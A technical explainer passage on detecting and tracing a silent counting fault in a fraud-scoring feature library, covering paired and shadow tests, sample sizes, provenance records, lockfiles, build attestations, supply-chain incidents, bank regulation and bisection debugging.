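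Some tests don't need a stored correct answer. Rewriting every timestamp in another time zone, without changing the moment it refers to, must leave the count of recent payments the same. Adding one earlier payment within the window must raise the count by one. Version 2.4.8 fails the first test on any card that it undercounts in one time zone but not in the other.

The same idea applies to the fault at Equifax, whose code used a fixed date instead of the current one. If the fixed date happens to be the day of testing, every feature is correct that day. A test can reveal the fault by computing the age of a person's oldest account on two dates a month apart. The second age should be a month higher, but with a fixed date the two are the same.

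### A second implementation

The issuer can also write a second program that computes the same feature in a simpler way. L may keep running totals because it has to return a count within milliseconds, but the second program can be slow. Each night it could sample the day's payments, read each card's raw records, and count those in the window. If it counts five payments where L counted one, an engineer can read the records to see which count is right.

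This check can also find mistakes that both versions of L share, including any that have been there since the model went into service.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) presents a Google system that uses a paired check of this kind. According to ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, Google's live service logs a sample of its data, and the system matches these records with the corresponding training records to find features that differ. A difference between two records of the same event needs a more specific explanation than a difference between the two distributions, which might have many causes.

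Two programs can still make the same mistake if they share code. For example, a fault in a time-zone package that both use can give them the same wrong count. They can also disagree harmlessly, for instance because one includes the current payment and the other does not, so engineers have to agree on an exact definition of the feature first.

Running a model in a second program can also show whether a bad result comes from the model or from the software. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested a compressed language model whose accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. The fall was much smaller when they spot-checked the same model in a different program, which pointed to a bug in the first program.

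### Scoring payments side by side

Before releasing a new environment, the issuer can run it in shadow mode alongside the old one. The old environment keeps making the decisions while the new one computes features and scores for a copied sample of live payments. The team then compares the results for each payment. Solozobov describes this as standard practice at large payment processors and names Adyen, which runs "ghost" models this way. Those companies mainly use shadow mode to test new models, but it works equally well when the model stays the same and the libraries change.

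Both environments need identical raw input, including the card's earlier payments and the time of scoring. If the new environment looks up the card's history again two seconds later, another payment may have arrived, and the counts will differ even if the library has no fault. A new environment that keeps its own running totals also needs the past week's payments before it starts. Otherwise, its seven-day counts will be too low for the first seven days.

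This kind of comparison would find the fault in L quickly. If the issuer copies 1% of its payments, it compares 10,000 a day. If the fault affects 0.2% of traffic, about 20 of those would have different counts in the two environments, and the other 9,980 would have identical counts. Natural variation between payments would not hide the 20, because each payment is compared only with itself.

### How many inputs a comparison needs

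Let p be the share of payments that the new version affects. A randomly chosen payment is unaffected with probability 1 − p, so n independent choices all miss the fault with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes at least one affected payment is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one affected payment, the issuer has to check about n = 3 / p payments, where p is the share of payments affected and is small. If that share is 0.5%, the issuer needs about 600 payments. If it is one in a million, the issuer needs about 3 million, or three days of its entire traffic.

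| Where the inputs come from | What counts as affected | Share affected | Inputs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | wrong count, largest possible share | 0.5% | 600 |
| All payments | wrong count, likelier share | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| All payments | a much rarer fault | 0.0001% | 3,000,000 |
| All payments | fraud newly missed | 0.0024% | 125,000 |
| Confirmed frauds | fraud newly missed | 1.2% | 250 |
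| Unusual time-zone offsets | wrong count | 40% | 6 |

If the issuer checks 10,000 randomly chosen payments and finds no differences, the same formula gives 95% confidence that the affected share is below 3 / 10,000, or 0.03%. Up to 300 payments a day could still be affected. The calculation assumes that the payments are chosen independently, so 600 payments from 20 cards provide much less evidence than 600 payments from 600 cards.

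Random sampling is a poor way to find the errors that cost the most. Only 24 of the issuer's million daily payments are frauds that the old version flagged and the new one misses, so a random sample would need about 125,000 payments to have a 95% chance of including one. Among confirmed frauds, the rate is 24 in 2,000, so a random sample of 250 gives the same chance. Confirmed frauds should therefore make up much more of the issuer's sample than their 0.2% share of traffic, and they should be recent so that they reflect the methods thieves use now.

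Rare formats should get the same treatment. If the fault changes the count for 40% of payments with unusual time-zone offsets, a sample of ten of them has a 99.4% chance of including at least one affected payment. Only a few dozen offsets are in use worldwide, so ten payments from each make a sample of several hundred. A similar selection could cover phone prefixes, currencies, browsers, and any field that is sometimes empty, so nobody has to guess in advance which format the fault affects.

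The issuer still needs a random sample of payments to estimate how many customers a fault affects, because an oversampled test set does not represent normal traffic. A fault that affects 5% of the test set might affect only 0.1% of real payments.

### Why paired tests need less data

Suppose the issuer scores 2,000 old frauds that already have labels with both versions of L. The old version flags 1,600 and the new one 1,576, and all 24 changed decisions go from flagged to missed. If the upgrade had changed decisions at random, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 24 going from flagged to missed would be 1 in 2²⁴, or about one in 17 million.

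The evidence would be weak if the issuer measured the old version on one set of 2,000 frauds and the new version on another. The fall would still be 1.2 percentage points, but the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points because the two sets contain different frauds. In the paired test, the 1,976 frauds with unchanged decisions cancel out. The issuer also doesn't have to wait for labels, because the test uses past frauds that are already labeled.

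Kübler and colleagues at Amazon apply this reasoning to language models, which engineers often compress to make them cheaper to run. To check whether compression has made the answers worse, the researchers use a form of McNemar's 1947 test, which considers only the questions that exactly one of the two versions answers correctly. In a typical case from their work, the model answers about half of the questions correctly and 10% of the results change. Ignoring the pairing then overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, so an unpaired comparison would need roughly five times as many questions.

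They tested several compressed models on up to 25,282 questions. One model's accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points, and the chance of seeing such a large fall without a real decline was about 1 in 59,000. A larger model's accuracy fell by 0.3 points, which one of their tests found statistically significant, but the evidence was weaker, with a chance of about 1 in 40.

These experiments tested language models on exam-style questions, so the factor of five does not apply to fraud scores. Pairing helps more when fewer results change. A library upgrade that affects 0.2% of payments changes far fewer results than compression does, so pairing should help even more.

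Kübler and colleagues also recommend leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change, because they take time and add no information. They ran the original model ten times with some added randomness and removed the questions on which the result never changed. This nearly halved a set of 12,032 questions, and the remainder still contained 86% and 89% of the changed results in two compressed models. That supports choosing informative cases over a random sample. For fraud software, however, the method could remove cases that would reveal a fault. Small random changes would mainly affect payments near the threshold, so a Nepalese card with a score of 0.98 would look stable and be left out, even though its result could change if a faulty library miscounted its payments.

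### Expected differences after an upgrade

Legitimate upgrades also change features, so the team may find thousands of differences and learn to ignore them. Suppose the new version of L also standardises merchant names better, which changes a merchant feature for 30,000 payments a day. A team that compares only scores might see 32,000 changes and attribute them all to the improvement.

Comparing each feature separately makes the fault much easier to see. The release notes mention merchant names, so 30,000 changes in that feature are plausible, but they do not mention payment counts, so 2,000 changes there need an explanation. The comparison also identifies every affected payment in the sample, so an engineer can list what those payments have in common. All of them have an unusual time-zone offset, compared with 0.5% of payments in general. Searching for such a slice with fraud labels is far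 harder because the analyst does not know which payments the fault has touched.

The check is harder when the upgrade deliberately changes the same feature. If the new version includes payments made exactly 24 hours earlier, some counts should rise by one. The team can write down this prediction before it looks at the results. A count that falls from five to one does not fit the prediction, and neither does a rise for a card with no payment at the 24-hour boundary. If the release notes are too vague to support a prediction, an engineer can redo the counts by hand for a few dozen of the payments where they changed.

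### Numerical noise and cost

Two runs of the same software can give slightly different results. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged language model with the same command, 1.3% of its results switched between right and wrong. Harmless changes, such as using different hardware, switched up to 2.8%. Rounding caused these differences, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

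Fraud features usually have much less of this noise. A count of payments is a whole number, so the two environments should agree exactly, and a team can treat any difference as a fault until it finds the reason. Averages and scores need a small tolerance, which the team can choose by running the old environment twice on the same payments and measuring how much the results vary. If the two runs never differ by more than one part in a billion, a difference of one part in a thousand between the old and new environments is not caused by rounding.

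The issuer rarely needs to run every payment through two environments, which would roughly double the computing cost of scoring. Running a 1% sample through both adds about 1%, and the second computation can run a few minutes later on spare machines as long as it uses the stored input. Engineers' time is probably the larger expense, because they have to investigate the differences and keep the test inputs up to date.

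Delaying an upgrade can also be harmful, especially when it contains an urgent security fix. Known-answer tests take seconds or minutes. Scoring 5,000 selected old payments, including recent frauds and rare formats, would take less than 17 minutes per version on a single machine, even at 200 milliseconds each. The issuer could run both checks before the release and continue the larger comparison afterwards, with the old environment computing scores in the background.

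## What records link a score to the code that produced it

Even a careful comparison before release can miss a rare fault. The issuer may then learn of it weeks later, when a cardholder disputes a payment that the system scored at 0.04. To explain that score, an engineer first has to know which code computed it. The team may have rebuilt the scoring service several times since then, so the current version may not be the one that scored the payment.

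A provenance record links a score to the inputs, feature values, model and artifacts that produced it. The scoring service should write the record when it scores the payment, because much of this information is hard to recover later.

### The record for one payment

Suppose the invented issuer rebuilt its scoring service on 9 June, and three days later a thief made a fifth payment with a stolen card. The record for that payment might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

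| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Payment | number 5507312, €120 |
| Time and machine | 12 June, 14:03:27 UTC, scoring machine 14 |
| Raw input | stored copy of the payment and the card's earlier payments, hash 7be1… |
| Feature: recent payments | 1, computed 12 June at 14:03:27 in environment c94f… |
| Feature: average payment over 90 days | €41, computed 7 June at 02:10 in environment 30ad… |
| Feature definitions | revision 212 |
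| Model | hash 5d08… |
| Scoring environment | c94f… |
| Location table | edition of 1 June |
| Score and decision | 0.04, not flagged |

The scoring service computes the environment hash from the full list of artifact hashes and settings, so the hash changes if any of them changes. Millions of scores can share an environment, so the issuer stores the full list once and puts only the hash in each record. The location table has a separate entry because its supplier updates it on a different schedule.

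An engineer needs the raw input to see that the card had made five payments, and the feature value to see that the model received a count of one. With only the raw input, the engineer could recompute the feature today but could not be sure what the model received in June.

The raw input also has to be as it stood at 14:03:27. If the thief paid at 13:58 but a slow merchant sent the record at 14:05, the model could not have counted that payment. The issuer has to store both the time of each payment and the time its record arrived. Otherwise a later recount will include the late payment and make a correct feature look wrong.

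### Requested, resolved, installed and loaded

A company's records may contain only "L 2.4.8", which can mean four different things:

| What it could mean | In the example | Where an engineer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Version requested | any L from 2.4 up to but not including 3 | the project's list of dependencies |
| Version resolved | 2.4.8 | the lockfile |
| Artifact installed | the Linux file for 2.4.8, hash a1f3… | the files on the machine |
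| Code loaded | the code that the scoring program is running | the running program |

In June, the resolved version went from 2.4.0 to 2.4.8 while the request in the dependency list stayed the same, so an engineer who looks only at the list's history won't see the update.

If nobody kept the lockfile, it may be impossible to recreate. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) tried to generate missing lockfiles automatically for public software projects. This worked for over 96% of Rust projects but only 19.1% of Python projects, mainly because Python projects use so many different build tools. Even when it works, the new lockfile can list the wrong versions, because the installer normally chooses from those available today.

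A library's resolved version does not fully determine which artifact is installed. Under Python's lockfile standard, the *pylock.toml Specification* in the Python Packaging User Guide, the installer picks an artifact of that version that suits the machine. If none does, it can download the source code and build the library itself. The hash in the lockfile then covers the source code but not the built library.

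Two builds of the same source can differ. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, rebuilt thousands of published packages from source. Their rebuild of the Python package tidesurf produced different C code from the original release because the build tool Cython had changed from version 3.2.3 to 3.2.6, and the package's source files did not specify a Cython version.

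A company can also bypass its own lockfile by accident. Sharma (2026), in *elementary-data Compromised on PyPI and GHCR*, points out that many teams pin their Python package versions but download Docker images under the tag "latest". In April that tag pointed to an image containing the malicious release of elementary-data, 0.23.3. A team could have had 0.23.2 in its lockfile and 0.23.3 on its servers.

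The code installed on a machine can differ from the code a program has loaded. A program that started before an upgrade keeps the old code in memory after the new files are on disk. If a machine has two copies of a library, Python normally loads the first one it finds. The harmful code in elementary-data was in a file that Python reads every time it starts, so an engineer who checks only the packages that the scoring code uses would miss it.

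The scoring program can record which code it has loaded by listing the code files and their hashes. It should do this at start-up and again after scoring some payments, because programs load some files only on first use. Malicious code inside the program could falsify the list, so a separate program should also hash the files on the disk, including start-up files.

### Stored features of different ages

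Some features take too long to compute while a payment is pending, so the issuer computes them in advance and keeps them in a feature store, a database that the scoring service reads from.

In the record above, the issuer computed the 90-day average on 7 June, two days before the rebuild, when it still used L 2.4.0. It computed the count of recent payments with L 2.4.8. If the record had only one environment hash for the whole score, an engineer would wrongly attribute both values to 2.4.8. Each feature value therefore needs its own computation time and environment hash.

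Stored features can also make a sudden software fault look gradual. If a job recomputes the 90-day average for a different seventh of the cards each night, only 43% of cards have a value from the new version after three nights. A fault in that average would spread through the traffic over a week.

If the issuer reinstalls 2.4.0 on 30 June, the wrong values from 2.4.8 remain in use until the nightly job has replaced them all, which can take up to a week.

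Running totals can stay wrong for much longer. Some systems add each payment to a stored total and subtract it when it leaves the time window. If 2.4.8 failed to add a payment on 29 June, the card's 90-day total would be too low until 27 September, when the payment would have left the window anyway. If the software then subtracts the payment it never added, the total stays too low until somebody recomputes it.

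When several versions of the feature library have contributed to a running total, its record would have to list every environment that had updated it since the last full computation. It is simpler to recompute all running totals from the raw payments after each upgrade and each return to an older version.

Many feature stores keep only the latest value for each card. By the time a cardholder complains, the value the model used may have been overwritten. The scoring service should therefore copy every value it reads into the provenance record.

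### Lockfiles and bills of materials

A lockfile with hashes identifies the files that an installer was supposed to accept. If the installer checks the hashes, it rejects a different file published under the same version number. But the lockfile alone does not prove that anyone installed from it.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of a program's components. The two main formats are SPDX, an ISO standard, and CycloneDX, which the standards body Ecma has adopted, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025).

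The evidence an SBOM provides depends on what the tool read to produce it. If the tool read the lockfile, the SBOM contains the resolved versions in another format. If it examined the finished Docker image, the SBOM can list what is installed. In both cases, the running program may have loaded different code.

Both formats now have fields for machine learning, such as the model and its training data. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes adoption as limited and cites a survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with even ordinary SBOMs.

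An inventory of this kind can look more authoritative than its contents justify. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) produced inventories for models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, using a tool that collects what each model's publisher posted there. Another tool, *AIGen* (2026), combines data from the software that manages a model's training with text written by a language model. These inventories can help a company document a model, but to trace a score, an engineer needs hashes that the scoring system recorded while running.

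### Build attestations

An attestation is a signed statement of where and how a build system produced an artifact. A common type is SLSA provenance, which is named after a framework for securing software supply chains and uses in-toto, a general format for signed statements about the steps of making software. On PyPI, SLSA provenance identifies the source repository, the exact code revision and the automated workflow that built the artifact, according to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*.

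PyPI hosts attestations under PEP 740, a Python standard. The signer is normally an automated workflow in a named repository, which PyPI calls a Trusted Publisher, rather than a person with a long-lived key.

Measurements of how many packages have attestations vary widely. PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of the year's uploads included one. Solarin and colleagues found that only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in each of four registries, including PyPI, had one on their latest release. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found that 40% of the sampled PyPI packages had an attestation on at least one release.

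These figures differ mostly because they count different things. PyPI's figure counts uploads, so projects that release often have more weight in it. Solarin and colleagues counted every package once, including abandoned ones, while Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. A fraud team's main libraries are probably more like the packages in Santos-Grueiro's samples, but many of the team's dependencies will probably still have no attestation.

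Attestations helped investigators trace a December 2024 attack on ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the first malicious releases had attestations from the project's normal workflow. Investigators could therefore rule out a direct upload with a stolen token and look for tampering in the source code or the build. They found it in cached files that the build reused. The second set of malicious releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository, which pointed to a direct upload. The attacker had used an old token that nobody had revoked.

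### Matching an artifact to its source code

An attestation can identify the source code an artifact was built from. An engineer who wants independent evidence can, for example, rebuild the artifact from that source and compare the result with the published file.

Solarin and colleagues tried to automatically rebuild 34,005 packages from source and match them to the published versions. They accepted small differences that could not affect how the code runs, such as a changed documentation file. For PyPI packages without attestations, the software found the source and completed a build in 49.1% of cases, and 64.6% of those builds matched. The overall success rate for these packages was therefore about 32%, excluding packages with no link to a public repository.

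Packages with attestations had a higher success rate, but mostly because the projects that use them also have more orderly build processes. In a comparison of the same PyPI packages with and without the attestation data, the data raised the success rate by only 3.6 percentage points.

A failed match is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Most of the differences the researchers analysed came from changed build tools, files generated by the release workflow, or the workflow's edits to the source. Some attestations also identified the wrong revision of the code. They recorded the revision that started the workflow, but the workflow then edited the code and published a later one. Packages with compiled code were especially hard to match, and a feature library that has to return counts within milliseconds may well contain compiled code.

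### Lineage tools and model registries

Data lineage is a record of which programs read and wrote which data, and OpenLineage is an open standard for such records. A record in this format could show that the issuer's nightly job read the payments table at 02:00 and wrote the 90-day averages ten minutes later. Such records help an engineer find every feature that depends on a bad table. The basic record identifies the job but not the version of L it used, so the issuer has to add the environment hash.

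A model registry stores trained models, usually with their training settings and test results. MLflow, a widely used tool with a registry, can also save a list of the Python packages that a model needs. That list is good evidence of which library versions the team intended to use. But the scoring service can run the same model with other versions, as it did after the issuer's rebuild, so the registry cannot replace a record made at scoring time.

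Some research systems try to recover provenance from code written without such records. Vamsa, developed at Microsoft, analyses a Python script without running it to work out which dataset columns went into a model. mlinspect follows data through a program as it runs, including steps that use pandas, and checks whether a step changes the data's make-up. For example, it could show that a filter removed most customers from one region.

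Neither approach is designed to detect the fault in L. The issuer's script is identical before and after the rebuild, so analyzing it gives the same result both times. mlinspect could show that the count comes from L, but the rows going in and out would look normal. These systems are more useful for listing the features that depend on a suspect library, especially in old code that nobody fully understands.

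### Whether provenance identifies the culprit

Complete records would narrow the search for the fault in L but would not finish it. Suppose the scoring environment contains 200 packages. An engineer compares the package lists for environments 30ad… and c94f… and finds that 16 packages have changed. The engineer can rule out the other 184 this way in minutes.

All 16 packages changed at the same time, so the date of the fault doesn't show which one caused it. L is an obvious suspect because it counts payments, but if a time-zone package was also among the 16, it could have caused the same wrong count. To find the cause, the engineer has to run the code with different combinations of versions.

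The mistake may even be in a package that did not change. The pandas fault appeared only with an older pytz, so a company could have triggered it by upgrading pandas alone. The records would correctly show that pytz had not changed, yet upgrading pytz would have been one way to fix the fault.

A program's behaviour can also change while every hash stays the same. A program with a fixed date in its code, like Equifax's, can be correct when installed and wrong a month later. The LiteLLM release of October 2026 regularly checked for more code to download, and that code would not have appeared in any list of installed packages.

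A valid attestation does not prove that a package is safe either. On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious artifacts across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026) reports that all of them had valid attestations with the correct repository, workflow and branch. The attackers' code had run inside the project's own build and taken the identity token that the build used for signing, so everything in the attestations was accurate even though the packages were malicious.

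SLSA grades build systems by level. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from interfering with one another or accessing the signing key. Several reports described the TanStack packages as Level 3, but SLSA points out that the build service did not meet that standard and argues that one that did would have stopped this attack. This is plausible because the attackers relied on files left behind by an earlier build. But even Level 3 cannot show that the source code is correct or free of malicious code.

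The best warning in the TanStack case was in the build records, which showed that both runs that published the malicious packages had failed. That is unusual for a run that releases software, but standard tools for checking attestations ignore whether the run failed. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published during failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes.

LiteLLM started using Trusted Publishers after the March attack, as PyPI (2026) reported, but this did not prevent the malicious release in October.

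The elementary-data release, by contrast, probably had no attestation. Sharma found that the project's publishing workflow had uploaded it with a stored username and password. PyPI expects a Trusted Publisher to sign attestations, so a password upload would normally lack one, although nobody appears to have confirmed this for elementary-data. The release still looked legitimate in other ways, because the forged code change carried GitHub's "Verified" badge and the project's normal workflow built and published the package.

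### What a missing attestation means

A missing attestation can be a warning if earlier releases had one. The Python lockfile standard lets a team record the publisher's identity next to each package's hashes. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that users would then notice something odd when an attacker uploads a release directly. This would probably not have worked for elementary-data, because a project that publishes with a stored password is unlikely to have had attestations on its earlier releases.

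Santos-Grueiro tested a similar idea in pnpm, a JavaScript package installer with an optional setting that blocks a release if its publishing evidence is weaker than that of an earlier one. The setting blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages. Fourteen of those failures came from one security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, so a team that treated every missing attestation as an attack would have refused the fix.

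The setting would also have missed most attacks. Only 17.5% of the attacked npm packages in a large database of security notices had earlier evidence to compare with the malicious release. In a separate set of reconstructed attacks, the setting flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence to 15 of them. A missing attestation is therefore a good reason to examine a release, but it doesn't prove tampering.

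Attestations help even less with an honest mistake, which is the more likely cause of a changed fraud score. If L's maintainers wrote the counting error themselves, version 2.4.8 can still have a matching source revision, a valid attestation and the usual publisher.

### Storage and privacy

Provenance records are small. If the issuer's model used 87 features, like the bank model that Mestre and colleagues describe, each record would need about 20 bytes per feature for the value, its timestamp and a reference to its environment, or roughly 2 kilobytes in total with the other fields. A million records a day would take up 2 gigabytes, or 730 gigabytes a year before compression.

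Raw inputs can take much more space. If the issuer copied 100 earlier payments of 200 bytes each into every record, it would store another 20 gigabytes a day, or 7.3 terabytes a year. It could instead store each payment once, with its arrival time, and reconstruct the card's history when needed. That takes 73 gigabytes a year, but it works only if nobody edits or deletes the old payments.

At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte a month, even the larger archive would cost about $146 a month after a year. Storage is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Paying engineers to build and maintain the system will cost far more.

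The issuer should also keep the installed artifacts, because a file cannot be recreated from the hash that identifies it. Registries remove malicious releases, so Santos-Grueiro had to reconstruct the details of past attacks from published reports. Suspect artifacts belong in a restricted archive, where automatic builds cannot install them.

Privacy law is a more serious limit. Raw inputs can reveal where a person shops, travels and lives. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may keep identifiable personal data only as long as its purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period for fraud records, so the issuer has to choose one and justify it.

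A short retention period can make a late investigation impossible. If the issuer deletes raw inputs after 90 days and discovers the fault on day 120, it can no longer recompute the scores from the first 30 days. Some fraud labels take up to six months to arrive, so the issuer could easily discover a fault this late. It could keep all inputs for a few months, then keep only those for confirmed frauds and a random sample for longer.

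The issuer can also replace names and card numbers with random codes. A count of recent payments still works if each card always has the same code. But a phone-number feature may need the real number, because the fault could depend on its prefix. Removing details that look unnecessary can also hide the fault. If the issuer converted every timestamp to Greenwich time before storing it, the Nepalese offset would be lost and L 2.4.8 might count the stored payments correctly.

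### What bank rules require

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced the guidance on bank models that had applied since 2011. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced the new text in *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve announced the same text in *SR 26-2* (2026). It covers model testing, monitoring and products from outside suppliers, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

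The new guidance is not enforceable. The OCC announced that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. A bank that keeps no provenance records would therefore not be criticised on the basis of this guidance alone, although other laws may require it to keep some of the same information.

The guidance also defines a model as something that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. This clearly includes a fraud model but excludes simple arithmetic and software that doesn't use such theories. A library that only counts payments is therefore not a model. A bank could still examine the library as part of the fraud model's inputs, but the bank's list of models might not include it.

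Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and many other financial firms to record, test and approve changes to their software. Its technical rules also require firms to track the outside libraries, including open-source ones, in services that support critical or important functions. An issuer that follows these rules should have a record of the upgrade from L 2.4.0 to 2.4.8, but DORA does not require it to link each fraud score to the library version that produced it.

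## How to trace the fault to one version

The provenance records narrow the search to the 16 packages that changed when the issuer rebuilt its scoring service on 9 June. To find which one reduced a count of five payments to one, an engineer has to swap packages and recheck the count.

Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, define a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have occurred. Establishing a cause therefore requires an experiment in which someone removes the suspected cause and checks that the effect disappears. They argue that analysis without such a test can only rule causes out.

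To find what changed a fraud score, the engineer swaps one artifact and keeps the raw input, model, settings and reference data the same. If the score shift appears only with that artifact, the artifact caused the shift for that payment.

### Saving the evidence before the repair

Suppose an analyst notices on 30 June that there are more complaints from customers in Nepal about missed fraud. Rebuilding the scoring service with the old packages is the quickest remedy, but it can erase files that an investigation needs. Before rebuilding, the issuer should take one scoring machine out of service, copy its disk and its list of loaded code, and stop the automatic deletion of logs, raw inputs and old Docker images. If that takes an hour, the issuer will miss about one extra fraud.

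The issuer also needs its own copy of every suspect artifact. For example, none of the four malicious releases from the ultralytics attack is still on PyPI. There may be a copy in an internal package store, a build cache or a Docker image, and the engineer can compare its hash with the one in the provenance record. If there is no copy, the engineer can still test the other 15 packages. If none of them produces the fault, the missing release is the likely cause, but ruling out the others is weaker evidence than testing the release directly.

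Unless the issuer has ruled out a compromise, it should also replace every password and key that the scoring service could read, because an attacker who copied them can still use them after the package is removed.

### Replaying the suspect payments

The engineer next chooses payments to replay, such as 40 missed frauds from the slice and 40 ordinary payments from outside it whose scores should not change. If those scores change too, either the fault affects more payments than the issuer thought or the replay contains a mistake.

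The replay runs on a separate machine with no connection to the internet or the live systems, so a malicious package cannot send anything out and the replay cannot overwrite values in the live feature store. The engineer sets the machine's clock to the time of the original scoring. Features the issuer computed in advance, such as the 90-day average, come from the provenance record, because recomputing them would change something besides the library version.

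The first run uses environment c94f…, which produced the disputed scores. For payment 5507312, it should return a count of one and a score of 0.04, as it did on 12 June. If it doesn't, the replay does not yet match the original conditions, and comparing it with another environment would mean little. The engineer then repeats the run in 30ad…, the environment from before the rebuild, and gets a count of five and a score of 0.62.

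An issuer that doesn't know when the fault began can search backwards through its old environments. NVIDIA's *Triage tool* does this for JAX, a machine learning library. It runs a failing test in older and older containers (packaged environments much like the issuer's Docker images), roughly doubling the distance back each time until the test passes, and then repeatedly halves the remaining interval. In NVIDIA's example, a test failed on 15 October 2024. Trying 12 containers narrowed the start of the failure to between 18 and 19 September, and ten more builds identified the responsible code change. The whole search took 75 minutes.

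### Finding the first value that differs

One wrong value can affect many later ones. Suppose the model uses the count of a card's recent payments and also the ratio of that count to the card's usual count. Both differ between the two environments, but the ratio is wrong only because the count is.

The engineer lists the values in the order the software computes them and looks for the first difference. For payment 5507312, both environments read the same five timestamps, but L 2.4.8 then keeps only one of the five payments in its time window. From here on, the engineer can test this count instead of the score, because the count is quicker to compute and does not depend on the model.

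The card may have a hundred earlier payments, most of them irrelevant to the fault. Software can remove them in groups and keep each removal as long as the two environments still give different results. Cleve and Zeller used this method on a web page that made an early version of the Mozilla browser fail during printing. After 57 tests, their software had cut the page from 896 lines to one that still caused the failure. For L, the result might be two payments made ten minutes apart at UTC+5:45, which the old version counts as two and the new version as one.

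### Bisecting the packages and the releases

A rebuild can also change Python, system files and settings. So before searching the 16 packages, the engineer should install all 16 old versions in the new environment. If the count returns to five, the cause is among those packages. NVIDIA's program does a similar check by rebuilding the last good code inside the first bad container. If the test still fails there, the cause is something else in the container, and searching the code changes will not find it.

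The engineer can now bisect the packages, which means testing half of the remaining suspects each time. Suppose the packages have numbers from 1 to 16 and L is number 7. Each test starts from the old environment and adds some of the new versions:

| Test | New versions installed | Count | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | packages 1 to 8 | 1 | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | packages 1 to 4 | 5 | 5 to 8 |
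| 3 | packages 5 and 6 | 5 | 7 and 8 |
| 4 | package 7 | 1 | 7, which is L |

*debbisect*, a tool for the Debian operating system, bisects by date and then installs the changed packages one by one. In Debian's example, it traced a failure in November 2018 to an upgrade of Python from 3.6.7 to 3.7.1. Testing one package at a time could take the issuer 16 tests instead of four, but this hardly matters if each test takes two minutes. Testing L first is also reasonable because it is the package that counts payments. Doing so saves three tests if L is at fault and adds only one if it isn't.

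L has had eight releases since 2.4.0, so finding the one that introduced the fault takes three more tests. Version 2.4.4 returns five, 2.4.6 returns one, and 2.4.5 returns five. The fault therefore began in 2.4.6, a release the issuer never installed. The findings should name both 2.4.8, which produced the issuer's wrong scores, and 2.4.6, whose changes the maintainers need to examine.

If the source code is public, the engineer can continue the search through the individual code changes, or commits, between 2.4.5 and 2.4.6. With 60 commits, this takes about six tests. *BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,172 bug reports from the Linux kernel, the compiler GCC and the database MariaDB, and found that half of the responsible commits were among the newest 0.69% at the time of the report. Its program tests recent commits sooner and needed about 26% fewer steps on average,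 which makes little difference within a range of 60 commits. The pattern may also be weaker for silent faults, because people take longer to notice and report them.

Language models can also suggest which commit introduced a fault. *LLMBisect* (2025) used one to try to trace 200 known security faults to the commits that introduced them, and it was wrong in 18 cases. An engineer could use such a suggestion to decide what to test first, but would still have to run the code from before and after the commit.

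### Confirming the result in both directions

The fourth test in the table showed that L 2.4.8 causes the fault when everything else is old. The engineer should also put L 2.4.0 back into the new environment, leave the other 15 packages at their new versions, and check that the fault disappears.

| Other 15 packages | Version of L | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | 2.4.0 | 5 | 0.62 |
| old | 2.4.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
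| new | 2.4.0 | 5 | 0.62 |
| new | 2.4.8 | 1 | 0.04 |

In this table, the count depends only on the version of L. If L 2.4.8 had caused the fault only alongside the other new packages, it would have been acting together with at least one of them. If the count had stayed at one with L 2.4.0 restored in the new environment, another package would have been causing the fault without L 2.4.8.

The engineer should run all four combinations on every selected payment, not just the one that started the investigation. If restoring L corrects the count for 36 of the 40 missed frauds, the other four need a separate explanation. They may be frauds the model would have missed anyway, in which case their features should be correct.

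### When two packages cause the fault together

Bisection assumes that one package is responsible. Suppose that L 2.4.8 miscounts only when a new version of a time-zone package, number 12, is also present. In the first test, packages 1 to 8 are new and the count is correct, so the engineer wrongly clears all eight, including L. Every later test also returns the correct count of five, because those tests use the old version of L. After four tests, only package 16 is left, although it has nothing to do with the fault. The engineer discovers the mistake when confirming the result, because the new version of package 16 alone does not change the count.

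Delta debugging, which Cleve and Zeller describe, can find such combinations. It starts with the full set of changes, which is known to produce the fault, and tries to make the set smaller:

1. Split the changes into two groups and test each group alone. If one produces the fault, discard the other and start again with the smaller set.
2. If neither does, test what remains when each group is left out. If the fault is still there without a group, discard that group.
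3. If no group can go, split the changes into twice as many groups and repeat.
4. Stop when removing any single remaining change makes the fault disappear.

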